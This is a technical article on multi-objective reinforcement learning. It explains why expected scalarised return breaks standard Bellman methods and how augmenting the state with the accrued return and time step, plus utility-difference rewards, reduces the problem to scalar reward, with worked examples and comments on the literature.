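# Reducing expected-utility multi-objective agents to scalar reward through state augmentation

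## Why expected utility over several objectives breaks ordinary reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Standard methods look for the behaviour with the highest average total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with several, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a hydroelectric reservoir whose operator wants plenty of electricity, few irrigation shortfalls and a low risk of flooding, but cannot get the best result on all three at once.

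Sometimes the operator can write down a utility function, a formula that scores any combination of total rewards across the objectives. If the formula is a weighted sum, standard reinforcement learning methods still work with little change. With any other formula, when the aim is the highest average utility per episode, these methods can settle on the wrong behaviour, and more training does not help. The known fix, called state augmentation, is to let the agent observe its own running totals alongside the state of the environment, and to give it the utility as an ordinary reward.

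### The single-reward case

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it:

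G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Later rewards count for less when the discount factor γ is below 1. When γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards, which works as long as episodes end.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, distinguishes Markov policies, which depend only on the current state, from general policies, which can depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. There are far more general policies, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. But an agent in an ordinary MDP can ignore general policies, because with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, some policy that fixes one action per state does at least as well as any other.

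The tool for finding such a policy is the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the highest expected return the agent can get starting from state s. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the landing places, for the best action. An algorithm named value iteration starts from arbitrary guesses for V and applies the right-hand side again and again. Ding's proof that it works shows that, for γ below 1, each pass shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ. Q-learning, a method that does not need to know P, solves an equation of the same form from sampled experience.

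All of this rests on addition. Suppose the agent is partway through an episode and has already collected an amount z. It should now maximise the expected value of z plus whatever is still to come. But z is a fixed number by this point, so it drops out of both the average and the maximum:

max E[z + future] = z + max E[future]

The best action on the right-hand side does not depend on z, so the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected.

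### Two places to apply the utility function

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP in which each step gives a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. The vector return, G, is the sum of these vectors, discounted if the problem uses discounting. If an episode at the reservoir is a year, G might contain the year's electricity, irrigation shortfall and flood damage, the last two with minus signs.

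Vectors do not line up from worst to best. One policy may produce more electricity and another fewer floods, and the numbers alone cannot settle which is better. The utility function u does, by turning a vector return into one number. Researchers mostly assume that u never falls when one objective improves and the others stay put. That still leaves open when to apply it, and there are two standard answers:

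Expected scalarised return: ESR = E[u(G)]

Scalarised expected return: SER = u(E[G])

ESR applies u to each episode's return vector and then averages the resulting scores, whereas SER averages the return vectors first and applies u once, to the mean vector.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate ESR with a patient who goes through a treatment once and lives with the result. What counts is the expected utility of a single course of treatment, because no individual patient experiences the average outcome over many patients. Their example for SER is a company whose servers process large numbers of video-editing jobs every day. One slow job hardly matters, so the company can reasonably judge the system by average power consumption, throughput and latency.

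The same task can call for either SER or ESR, depending on the circumstances. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commute. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each trip has to succeed by itself, so ESR fits.

The choice between SER and ESR can reverse the ranking of two policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a problem in which one policy has an expected return of 1.5γ/(1−γ) in each of two objectives and another has γ/(1−γ) in each. At γ = 0.9 that is 13.5 against 9, so SER favours the first policy. But the first policy earns zero utility in every episode, so ESR favours the second. Averaging returns over episodes can hide this problem when each episode yields a return in one objective but little or none in the other, and u rewards only having both.

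For a linear utility function the distinction disappears. If u(G) = w·G, a weighted sum with fixed weights w, then

E[w·G] = w·E[G]

because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Moreover, w·G is itself the discounted total of w·r₀, w·r₁ and so on. The designer can therefore pay the agent the single number w·r at each step, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again, Bellman equation included. In *AETDICE* (2026), a joint treatment of the two criteria, the whole split between ESR and SER comes from the loss of this property: once u is nonlinear, taking the expectation and applying u no longer commute.

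### Why the Bellman equation fails

Take ESR as the goal, with a nonlinear u. Let z now be the accrued return, the part of the vector return that the agent has already collected. From the current state onward it should maximise E[u(z + future)], and this time z cannot drop out, because it sits inside u. Hayes and colleagues write the failure as an inequality:

max E[u(z + future)] ≠ u(z) + max E[u(future)]

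Here "future" is the discounted sum of the reward vectors still to come. A Bellman-style calculation requires the form on the right-hand side, which adds a score for the past to the best available score for the future. But the past and the future can't be scored separately, because the value of another unit of irrigation water depends on how much the farms have already received.

Despite the inequality, an agent can still choose the best action if that action is the same for every z, as it is for some nonlinear utility functions. For example, with u(G) = −exp(−w·G) and no discounting, u(z + future) equals exp(−w·z) times u(future), so z scales the utility of every option by the same positive constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. With minimums, products and thresholds, the best action can change with z, and then no rule that looks only at the state can pick it every time.

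The same problem arises with a single objective when u is nonlinear. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) treats the ordinary MDP as a MOMDP with a reward vector of length one. One of its examples is a mining company that earns a fixed price per unit but suffers a penalty and a loss of reputation if its total falls short of its contracts. The company can work as usual or commit most of its workforce to risky exploratory digging. A company that will miss its contracts if it works normally has a reason to take the risk, while one that has already met them lacks that reason, even if their mines are identical.

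Applying u to each step's reward vector and adding up the results produces an ordinary MDP, but it changes the objective. Mertens and colleagues call this criterion "returns of scalarised rewards" and think it right for some problems. In their example, employees who handle toxic substances can be harmed by a single day's dose, by the total over a month, or by low exposure over years. The per-step criterion suits the first kind of harm, ESR the second (if an episode is a month) and SER the third. When utility depends on an episode's total, the per-step criterion can lead to a very poor policy.

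### A two-step example

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example that is probably close to the smallest in which this matters. An episode has two steps. In the first, any action takes the agent to a middle state and gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. In the middle state, the agent chooses between an action with reward (0,4) and one with reward (4,0), and the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted. The utility u is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards, which is a simple way to express a preference for fairness between them.

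| First reward | Second reward | Vector return | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | (0,4) | (4,4) | 4 |
| (4,0) | (4,0) | (8,0) | 0 |
| (0,4) | (4,0) | (4,4) | 4 |
| (0,4) | (0,4) | (0,8) | 0 |

A policy that remembers the first reward can always choose the opposite one. Every episode then ends at (4,4), and the ESR is 4. No policy can do better, because the two steps yield eight units in total and the smaller share is at most four.

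Now take a policy that sees only the state. The middle state looks the same after either first reward, so the policy must behave the same way in both cases. Let it choose (0,4) with probability p. Half the time the first reward was (4,0), and the totals come out even with probability p. The other half of the time they come out even with probability 1 − p. Overall the chance is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

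whatever p is. Half the episodes score 4, half score 0, and the ESR is 2. Randomising does not help, and neither would a perfect model of the environment, because the missing fact is not in the state.

The middle state is Markov in the usual sense, because knowing the first reward does not help predict the rewards from the two actions. The first reward matters only for judging how much those later rewards are worth. The guarantee for ordinary MDPs, that some state-only policy is as good as any other policy, does not apply here because it holds for expected sums of scalar rewards, and the smaller of two totals is not such a sum.

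The inequality from Hayes and colleagues holds for these numbers. After a first reward of (4,0), the left-hand side is 4, since choosing (0,4) brings the totals to (4,4). The right-hand side is 0, because u(4,0) is 0 and the best that either second reward scores by itself is also 0. Applying u to each step's reward separately also fails, because every reward vector in the problem contains a zero, so every step would score 0 and all policies would tie.

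SER scores the same policies differently. An agent that flips a fair coin in the middle state has an average return of (4,4), so its SER is 4, the same as that of the agent that remembers, but its ESR is only 2. Someone who cared only about long-run averages would not need memory in this problem, though Vamplew and Foale note that SER can require it in others. If the utility function weighted the objectives equally instead of taking their minimum, every row of the table would score the same, and the choice in the middle state would not matter.

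A toy problem like this shows that an agent can lose half of the attainable utility by ignoring past rewards, but it doesn't show how often real tasks carry such a large penalty. Vamplew and Foale point to special cases in which the state alone may be enough, because the agent always arrives in a given state with the same accrued return. One is an environment that gives no reward until the final step. The other is a fully deterministic environment, though here the agent must also never return to a state it has left. Suppose an agent visits a single state twice and chooses between (4,0) and (0,4) each time. The best plan is to take one of each, but a rule that fixes one action per state takes the same reward twice and scores zero. A step counter would be enough memory to solve this problem, but it wouldn't help in Vamplew and Foale's, where the agent always reaches the middle state at the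 same time step.

Outside such cases, the problem itself requires memory, so changing the algorithm does not remove the need for it. Vamplew and Foale observe that this applies equally to methods that estimate values and methods that search directly among policies.

In the two-step problem, the agent has to remember a single vector. A general policy in Ding's sense may depend on the entire history of the episode, and a learner that treated every possible history as a separate state would be impractical for all but short tasks. This raises the questions of how much of the history an agent must remember and whether, with that memory, an ordinary learner with a scalar reward can solve the problem.

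## The construction and its proof

To maximise expected scalarised return (ESR), an agent needs to know only the current state of the environment, the accrued return, and the number of steps it has taken. If the agent's state includes all three, the designer can give the utility as an ordinary scalar reward, and standard reinforcement learning methods work again. Most of the difficulty comes from discounting, which is applied twice, once in the vector return and once inside the learner.

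### The augmented process

The construction starts with a MOMDP that has transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), reward vectors r and discount factor γ. The augmented process keeps the same actions and dynamics and changes only the definition of a state.

1. An augmented state is a triple (s, z, t), where s is the environment state, z is the accrued return and t is the number of steps taken.
2. Every episode starts at (s₀, 0, 0), with nothing collected and no steps taken.
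3. When the agent takes action a in (s, z, t), the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′|s,a) and gives a reward vector r. The next augmented state is (s′, z + γᵗr, t + 1).

The factor γᵗ gives each reward the weight it has in the vector return G, so z equals G when the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of (1,0), (0,2) and (3,0), z goes from (0,0) to (1,0), then (1,1.8), then (3.43,1.8).

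This process is Markov. Suppose for now that s and a determine the reward vector. Then the current triple and the action determine the new z and t, and s′ has the same distribution as in the original process. *AETDICE* writes the new transition probability as P(s′|s,a) times an indicator, which is 1 if the new accrued return equals the old one plus the reward and 0 otherwise.

A policy that conditions on (s, z, t) is therefore a Markov policy of the augmented process. In the original MOMDP, the same policy depends on history, because it may choose different actions in the same state when past rewards differ.

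### Two ways to pay the utility

In an episode of length T, the terminal utility reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals u(z_T). Since z_T is the vector return G, the agent's total reward for the episode is u(G), and the average of this total over episodes is the ESR by definition.

The utility-difference reward arrives at every step and equals the change in the utility of the accrued return, u(z_{t+1}) − u(z_t). Over an episode these rewards add up to

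[u(z₁) − u(z₀)] + [u(z₂) − u(z₁)] + … + [u(z_T) − u(z_{T−1})] = u(z_T) − u(z₀)

Each term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends survive. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Since z₀ = 0 and z_T = G, the total is u(G) − u(0). This is true of every single episode, whatever the agent did in it, so it is also true on average for every policy:

E[sum of utility-difference rewards] = ESR − u(0)

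Because the constant u(0) is the same for all policies, the policy with the highest expected scalar return also has the highest ESR. The argument requires only that u be finite at every return accrued along the trajectory. *AETDICE* removes the constant by setting the first reward to u(r₀) instead of u(r₀) − u(0).

Proposition 4.1 of *AETDICE* is this equality in a slightly wider setting. The paper scores a policy by applying an inner function to each episode's vector return, averaging the results, and applying an outer function to the averages. If the outer function is linear, it can be moved inside the average and combined with the inner function into a single utility function. The score then equals the expected sum of utility differences. The proposition does not apply when the outer function is nonlinear.

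When u is a weighted sum, w·G, the utility-difference reward is w·γᵗr. This reward does not depend on z, so the agent gains nothing from seeing its accrued return.

### The two-step example, solved

In Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem, the first step gives (4,0) or (0,4) at random, and the agent then chooses between those same two rewards. Rewards are not discounted, and the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. Augmentation splits the middle state into two, (middle, (4,0), 1) and (middle, (0,4), 1), so the agent can act differently in each.

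The table gives the scalar rewards at the two steps when the first reward is (4,0). The case of (0,4) is symmetric. The last two columns replace the minimum with another utility function that also favours balance, the sum of the square roots of the two totals.

| Second reward | Minimum, terminal | Minimum, difference | Square roots, terminal | Square roots, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,4) | 0, then 4 | 0, then 4 | 0, then 4 | 2, then 2 |
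| (4,0) | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 2.83 | 2, then 0.83 |

When utility is the minimum of the two totals, the two forms of reward are identical, because the smaller total is still zero after the first step and utility can change only at the second. In (middle, (4,0), 1), the action with reward (0,4) has value 4 and the action with reward (4,0) has value 0. In (middle, (0,4), 1), these values are swapped. Both middle states therefore have value 4, and the starting state has value ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4, which is the best possible ESR. A learner given only the environment state would not distinguish the two cases and would estimate a value of 2 for both actions.

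The two forms of reward give different action values in the square-root example. Under the terminal utility reward, the two actions in the middle state are worth 4 and 2.83. Under the utility-difference reward, they are worth 2 and 0.83, because the agent has already received a utility difference of 2 for its first reward. The ranking of the actions and the gap between their values are the same under both forms, and the starting state is worth 4 under both.

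### Why the rest of the history does not matter

The telescoping sum shows that the scalar reward ranks policies correctly. It leaves open whether an agent could do still better by looking at its full history. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that it could not. Write k for the number of steps left out of T, and R(s,a) for the reward vector. They define a function V by working backwards from the end of the episode:

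V(s, z, 0) = u(z)

V(s, z, k) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′, z + γ^(T−k) R(s,a), k − 1)

The paper proves by induction on k that V(s, z, k) is the highest expected utility any policy can reach from that point, even a policy with access to every past state and action.

With no steps left, the vector return is z and its utility is u(z), whatever route the agent took, so the claim holds for k = 0.

Now suppose the claim holds with k − 1 steps left, and consider an agent with k steps left and some history. It takes an action a, collects R(s,a) and lands in some state s′. From there the best it can achieve is V(s′, z′, k − 1), where the new accrued return z′ depends on the history only through z. The agent can choose a separate continuation for each s′, so it can achieve the best value in all of them. The expected utility of starting with a is then the average of these best values, which depends only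 on s, z, k and a. Picking an action at random cannot help, because it yields a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So the claim holds with k steps left, and by induction it holds back to the start.

The recursion is the Bellman equation of the augmented process under the terminal utility reward. It has no term for immediate reward because all reward comes at the end. Peng and colleagues base a planning algorithm, RAVI, on this recursion.

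One step of the recursion shows how z affects which action is best. In an example from *AETDICE*, the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, and the agent's last action adds (9,1), (4,4) or (1,9). If the agent has collected nothing so far, these actions give utilities of log 9, log 16 and log 9, so (4,4) is best. If it has already collected (2,0), the final totals are (11,1), (6,4) or (3,9), with utilities of log 11, log 24 and log 27, so (1,9) is best.

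### The learner's own discount factor

The telescoping sum adds up the scalar rewards without discounting them. Most reinforcement learning software does discount, often with a factor of 0.99. If the designer pays plain utility differences to such a learner, it maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [u(z_{t+1}) − u(z_t)]

and the middle terms no longer cancel. Collecting the terms for each z gives

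γ^(T−1) u(z_T) − u(z₀) + (1 − γ) [u(z₁) + γu(z₂) + … + γ^(T−2) u(z_{T−1})]

The part in square brackets rewards the agent for having high utility in the middle of the episode, which is irrelevant to ESR. The agent can therefore learn to collect utility early, even if this makes the final result worse.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, the vector return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards, and the utility is the smaller of the two totals. A quick plan earns (3,3) on the first step and nothing afterwards. A slower plan earns nothing until the last step and then (4,4), so it is better, with a utility of 4 against 3. But a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 values the slower plan at 4 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.55, and the quick plan at 3, so it picks the quick plan.

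Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(−t):

reward at step t = γ^(−t) [u(z_{t+1}) − u(z_t)]

Their Theorem 2 states that the optimal policy for this scalar reward, in the environment with the augmented state, has the highest expected utility of any policy. The appendix has proofs of the paper's other two theorems but not of this one, which can be proved in one line. The learner multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the reward's factor of γ⁻ᵗ, and the sum telescopes to u(G) − u(0) as before. In the ten-step example, the slower plan now earns about 10.3 on the last step, which the learner discounts back to 4.

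In the setting of Cai and colleagues, the vector return already includes the discount factor, so an uncorrected learner discounts twice. With a linear utility, the utility difference at step t is w·γᵗr, and the learner multiplies it by another γᵗ, giving the reward a weight of γ^(2t). A designer who wanted a discount factor of 0.99 would in effect get about 0.98. With the correction, the reward at every step is the ordinary weighted sum w·r.

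Discounting does less harm to the terminal utility reward. The learner's discounting multiplies u(G) by γ^(T−1). If all episodes have the same length, this factor is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. If lengths vary, the agent has an incentive to end episodes early when utilities are positive and prolong them when utilities are negative.

The correction factor grows exponentially. For γ = 0.99 it is about 2.7 at step 100, 152 at step 500 and 23,000 at step 1,000. Whether this is harmful depends on the utility function. If the vector return uses the same γ, a reward at step t changes z by an amount proportional to γᵗ. For a utility such as the minimum, which never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, the utility difference shrinks at least as fast as the correction grows, so their product never exceeds the largest entry of r. This bound fails for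 a utility with a jump. If u goes from 0 to 1 when a total reaches some target, the reward for reaching it is 1 on the first step and 152 at step 500. The two rewards are equal after discounting, but a neural network that estimates values has to fit numbers of very different sizes, which probably makes learning noisier.

A simpler option is to set the learner's own discount factor to 1 and keep γ only inside z. The recursion of Peng and colleagues does this, with γ appearing only in the update of the accrued return. *AETDICE* uses fixed-length episodes and no discounting. A learner discount factor of 1 removes the guarantee that each pass of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ. This matters little for episodes of T steps, because working backwards from the end gives the exact answer after T passes. The corrected reward is more useful for very long episodes or ones without a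 fixed end.

### Why the time step belongs in the state

It's tempting to leave t out, since z already seems to summarise the past. But the agent may need t for two separate reasons.

A deadline can change the best action even when the agent's place and accrued return are the same. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a cook who gathers fish at a river and wood in a forest before lighting a fire at 5 PM. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of fish or half the number of pieces of wood (rounded down), whichever is smaller. With two fish and five steps left before the deadline, the cook should leave for the forest, which takes one step, and try to find four pieces of wood. With two fish and fifty steps left, the cook has plenty of time to catch more.

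The other reason is discounting, which matters even without a deadline. A reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the accrued return, so the same action has a smaller effect later. Take γ = 0.9 and let the utility be the smaller of two totals. The first step always gives a reward of (1,0). The agent then reaches a decision state, with equal probability either immediately, at t = 1, or after a detour without rewards, at t = 10. There it chooses between an action that gives (0,4) and one that gives (2,2), and the episode ends.

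| Arrival | Utility if it takes (0,4) | Utility if it takes (2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| t = 10 | 1 | 0.70 |

The accrued return is (1,0) on both arrivals, but the best action differs. An agent that knows t averages 1.4, while one that sees only s and z can average at most about 1.25, by taking (2,2) every time.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues make the general point in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may reach the same state with the same accrued return after different numbers of steps, and that the best action can then depend on the number of steps. They found no earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning that had pointed this out. Roijers and colleagues had written that the policy can ignore the time step t when there is no finite horizon, which is true without discounting but not in general. Cai and colleagues include t in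 the state, though a footnote gives the finite horizon as the only reason. Their construction would need t even without a finite horizon, because the factor γ^(−t) makes the scalar reward depend on it.

Because t can grow without limit, Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing γᵗ instead. This carries the same information when γ is below 1, and it always lies between 0 and 1, which suits a neural network better. If there is no discounting and no deadline, the agent doesn't need t or γᵗ.

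Peng and colleagues give a counterexample of their own in an appendix. The agent reaches a decision with accrued return (0, D) and chooses between action a, which pays (ε, R), and action b, which pays (2ε, 0). The utility is the first total plus the square of the second. They set D = (ε − δ)/(2R) for some positive δ smaller than ε, and after t steps the advantage of a over b works out at

γᵗ (γᵗR² − δ)

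If R is large, a is better early on, but b is better once γᵗR² has fallen below δ, so the agent has to know the time.

They also state that an agent that ignores time can lose an arbitrarily large share of the attainable utility. The example does not prove this stronger result. An agent that always chooses *a* makes the best choice on early arrivals. On late arrivals it loses at most γᵗδ compared with *b*, while the utility of *b* is at least 2γᵗε. Since δ is smaller than ε, the agent keeps more than half of the attainable utility in every case. A different example might still prove the stronger result.

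### Random rewards

So far, the state and action have determined the reward vector. Peng and colleagues also assume this, though they allow random transitions. They point out that the usual shortcut of replacing a random reward with its mean works for a linear objective but not for a nonlinear utility.

For example, each of the cook's attempts at fishing succeeds with probability 0.1, so the mean reward is a tenth of a fish. If z added up mean rewards, it would equal one fish after ten attempts. But there is a 35% chance that the cook has caught nothing by then, in which case walking to the forest is pointless unless there is no time left to fish. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same problem for a single reward, where simplifying the reward function introduces errors into the estimated distribution of the total.

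The fix is to add the reward the agent actually received to the accrued return. The recursion then averages over pairs of next state and reward vector instead of next states alone. The same induction works because the new accrued return still depends on the history only through the old one.

Random rewards also show why the augmented state is only half of the construction. Vamplew and colleagues consider a choice between two actions with three objectives, where the utility u is twice the first total minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7,−1,−5) or (7,−5,−1) with equal probability, and the utility is 14 − 5 = 9 either way. The other action always gives (8,−3,−3), for a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. Many multi-objective versions of Q-learning store each action's average reward vector and apply u to it. The random action's average is (7,−3,−3), which has a utility of 14 − 9 = 5, so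 such a learner chooses the other action and gets 2 less utility per episode than it could on average.

The scalar reward prevents this mistake. Adding z and t to the state isn't enough, since both actions start from the same augmented state. A learner that receives the utility as its reward gets 9 after both outcomes of the random action and 7 after the alternative, so it averages values of u.

### Episodes that never end

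If an episode has no last step, the agent never receives the terminal utility reward. The utility-difference reward still works if γ is below 1, the vector rewards are bounded, and u is continuous. After n steps, the utility-difference rewards add up to u(z_n) − u(0). As n grows, z_n converges to the full vector return G, so u(z_n) converges to u(G).

The utility function u must be continuous. Suppose there is one objective, the agent earns 1 at every step, and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, but the return accrued after any finite number of steps is below 10. If u is 1 for returns of at least 10 and 0 otherwise, the utility of the full return is 1, but the utility difference at every step is 0, so the agent is never rewarded for reaching 10.

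Peng and colleagues handle endless episodes by cutting them off. For d objectives with rewards between 0 and 1, they show that a horizon of

T ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) log(√d / (δ(1 − γ)))

steps loses at most ε in expected utility, where δ is a change in the return small enough to move the utility by less than ε. For two objectives, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 725 steps. That is a good deal longer than the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100.

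### Paying at the end or along the way

Both forms of reward have the same optimal policies, so the choice between them depends on how easily an agent can learn from each. With the terminal utility reward, an agent in a 500-step episode receives 499 zeros and then the utility of the whole episode, and it has to work out which of its actions affected the result. The utility-difference reward can give it feedback immediately.

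In the undiscounted case, the utility-difference reward is the terminal utility reward plus a bonus at each step that cancels out over the episode. This is reward shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. The expected future reward of every action in (s, z, t) falls by u(z), the amount the agent has already received, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

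How much feedback the agent gets along the way depends on u. In the two-step example, the minimum gave none. The cook's utility gives some, but only once the cook reaches the forest. Catching fish at the river earns no reward because the cook has no wood yet. In the forest, every second piece of wood earns a reward of 1 as long as there are fish left to grill. The agent still has to learn that the fishing made those rewards possible.

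The utility-difference reward requires u to be finite at every accrued return, while the terminal utility reward requires this only at the end. In the logarithmic example from *AETDICE*, the accrued returns before the last action are (0,0) or (2,0). The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the utility difference is undefined. A designer can add a small constant inside the logarithm, which changes the preferences slightly, or use the terminal utility reward instead.

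### Where the construction came from

Conditioning the policy on the accrued return is older than its use in multi-objective learning. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) considers problems with two criteria, where the designer may cap the probability that a single episode's return violates a limit. This probability is the expected value of a utility function that is 1 when the return violates the limit and 0 otherwise. Roijers and colleagues name Geibel's methods as one of two earlier approaches in which the policy depends on the accrued return.

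Operations researchers reached the same construction by studying risk. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Bäuerle and Rieder considered a decision-maker who minimises U⁻¹(E[U(Y)]), where Y is the total cost and U is an increasing function. This is the certain cost that the decision-maker finds exactly as bad as the random cost Y. Because U is increasing, minimising this quantity is equivalent to minimising E[U(Y)], which is ESR with a single objective and costs in place of rewards. The paper proves that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state space, gives conditions under which an optimal policy exists, and shows that value iteration finds the lowest discounted cost over an infinite horizon.

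In 2018, Roijers and colleagues brought the idea to multi-objective learning under ESR, with what they believed was the first method for that criterion. It is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly according to how well episodes turned out. An ordinary policy gradient weights each action by the rewards that came after it, but their method uses u(z + future), the utility of the whole episode, and lets the policy read s, z and t. This is equivalent to using a new scalar-reward problem, although they did not present it that way. If the only reward is u(G) at the end and there is no discounting, the rewards that follow any action add up to u(G), which is their weight.

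The utility-difference reward appeared in 2023 in DPMORL, a method by Cai and colleagues that trains a separate policy for each of many utility functions. *AETDICE* (2026) presents its own utility-difference reward as an advance on earlier ESR work that gave the utility only at the end. This description fits the one paper it cites on this point, by Peng and colleagues, whose recursion has no reward before the last step. It does not fit DPMORL, which *AETDICE* does not cite and which already used utility differences, with a correction for discounting that *AETDICE* does not need. The new contributions of *AETDICE* are to use this reward to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and to extend it to several utilities at once.

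## Which objectives the construction covers, and what that says about scalar reward

The construction covers every objective that scores each episode's vector return and averages the scores. The utility differences add up to u(G) − u(0) for any finite u. The utility can be the smaller of two totals, their product, or a threshold function that equals 1 if the year's flood damage stays below a limit and 0 otherwise, in which case the ESR is the probability of staying below the limit.

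Utility doesn't have to rise with reward, either. In their paper on utility-based reinforcement learning, Vamplew and colleagues suggest the utility −|ω − G| for a single-objective agent that should collect about ω units and no more. *AETDICE* trains a simulated walking robot on the ratio of distance to energy, with each raised to a power. This ratio is neither convex nor concave.

Some objectives depend on more than the totals. For example, the largest dose of a toxin on any single day can't be computed from the month's total. But an agent can keep a running maximum in its state just as it keeps a running sum. The proof still works because the new maximum depends only on the old one and the latest reward.

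A harder case is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. Vamplew and colleagues treat it as a utility function with the percentage as a parameter. However, whether an episode belongs to the worst 5% depends on what else the policy produces, so no fixed u can score the episode by itself. There is a standard way round this. For a share α of worst outcomes,

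CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }

For any fixed number b, the expression in braces is an expected utility, which an augmented agent can maximise. The designer solves the problem for many values of b and keeps the best solution.

### When a best policy exists

The telescoping sum ranks policies correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. One does exist if episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, because the backward recursion then compares only finitely many actions.

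In endless episodes, a best policy may not exist even when the utility rises strictly with every objective. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example with a single state, two actions with rewards (1,0) and (0,1000), and γ = 0.1. The utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and a small negative number otherwise. The agent has to take the first action at least once to avoid the negative number, but it gains by delaying. Taking the action only on the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only on the second 1,011.2, and only on the third 1,101.1. Longer delays bring the utility closer to 1,111.1 without reaching it, but never taking the action gives the negative number.

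*An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) proves that under SER, with finitely many states and actions and a continuous u, each starting state has a best policy. The policies' average return vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set.

If the utility function is not continuous, SER may have no optimal policy even in a one-step problem. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between (1,0) and (0,1), and the utility is x/2 + y plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. Choosing (1,0) with probability p > 0 gives an average return of (p, 1 − p) and a utility of 2 − p/2. The utility rises as p shrinks towards zero, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1, so no choice of p is optimal. Under ESR, the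 agent chooses (1,0), because an episode that ends there has utility 1.5 and one that ends at (0,1) has utility 1.

Rodriguez-Soto extends the continuity result to ESR and also claims that a policy that looks only at the environment state can be best among all policies. The claim assumes, without proof, that for any return a policy can produce, some state-only policy can produce it too. Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem is a counterexample. A coin flip in the middle state can produce every possible return, so the assumption holds, and the minimum is a continuous function. Yet state-only policies reach an ESR of 2, while a policy with memory reaches 4. (If the second reward is discounted by 0.9, these become 1.8 and 3.6.) The proof compares state-only policies only with each other.

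A weaker result holds for endless episodes. If γ is below 1, the utility is continuous, and there are finitely many states, actions and rewards, then a best policy exists, provided the policy can use the accrued return and the time step. This follows from a standard compactness argument, because cutting an episode off late enough hardly changes its utility.

Rodriguez-Soto also sets a stronger requirement that a single policy be best from every state, treating each as a fresh start. Under ESR this can fail even for a smooth utility such as x² + y². Suppose the first state gives (1,0) and leads to a second, where the agent chooses (0,6) or (4,4). Starting from the first state, the totals are (1,6) or (5,4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so (4,4) is better. Starting from the second state, the utilities are 36 and 32, so (0,6) is better. No policy that depends only on the current state can be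 best from both starting points. The augmented process removes this conflict because arriving at the second state with (1,0) and starting there with (0,0) are different augmented states.

### Why averages across episodes fall outside

SER applies u to the average return vector, and adding memory to the state cannot turn this objective into an ordinary scalar reward. In the logarithmic example from *AETDICE*, the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, and an agent that has collected nothing chooses among (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9).

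| Policy | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9,1) | (9,1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always (4,4) | (4,4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| (9,1) or (1,9), half the time each | (5,5) | log 25 | log 9 |

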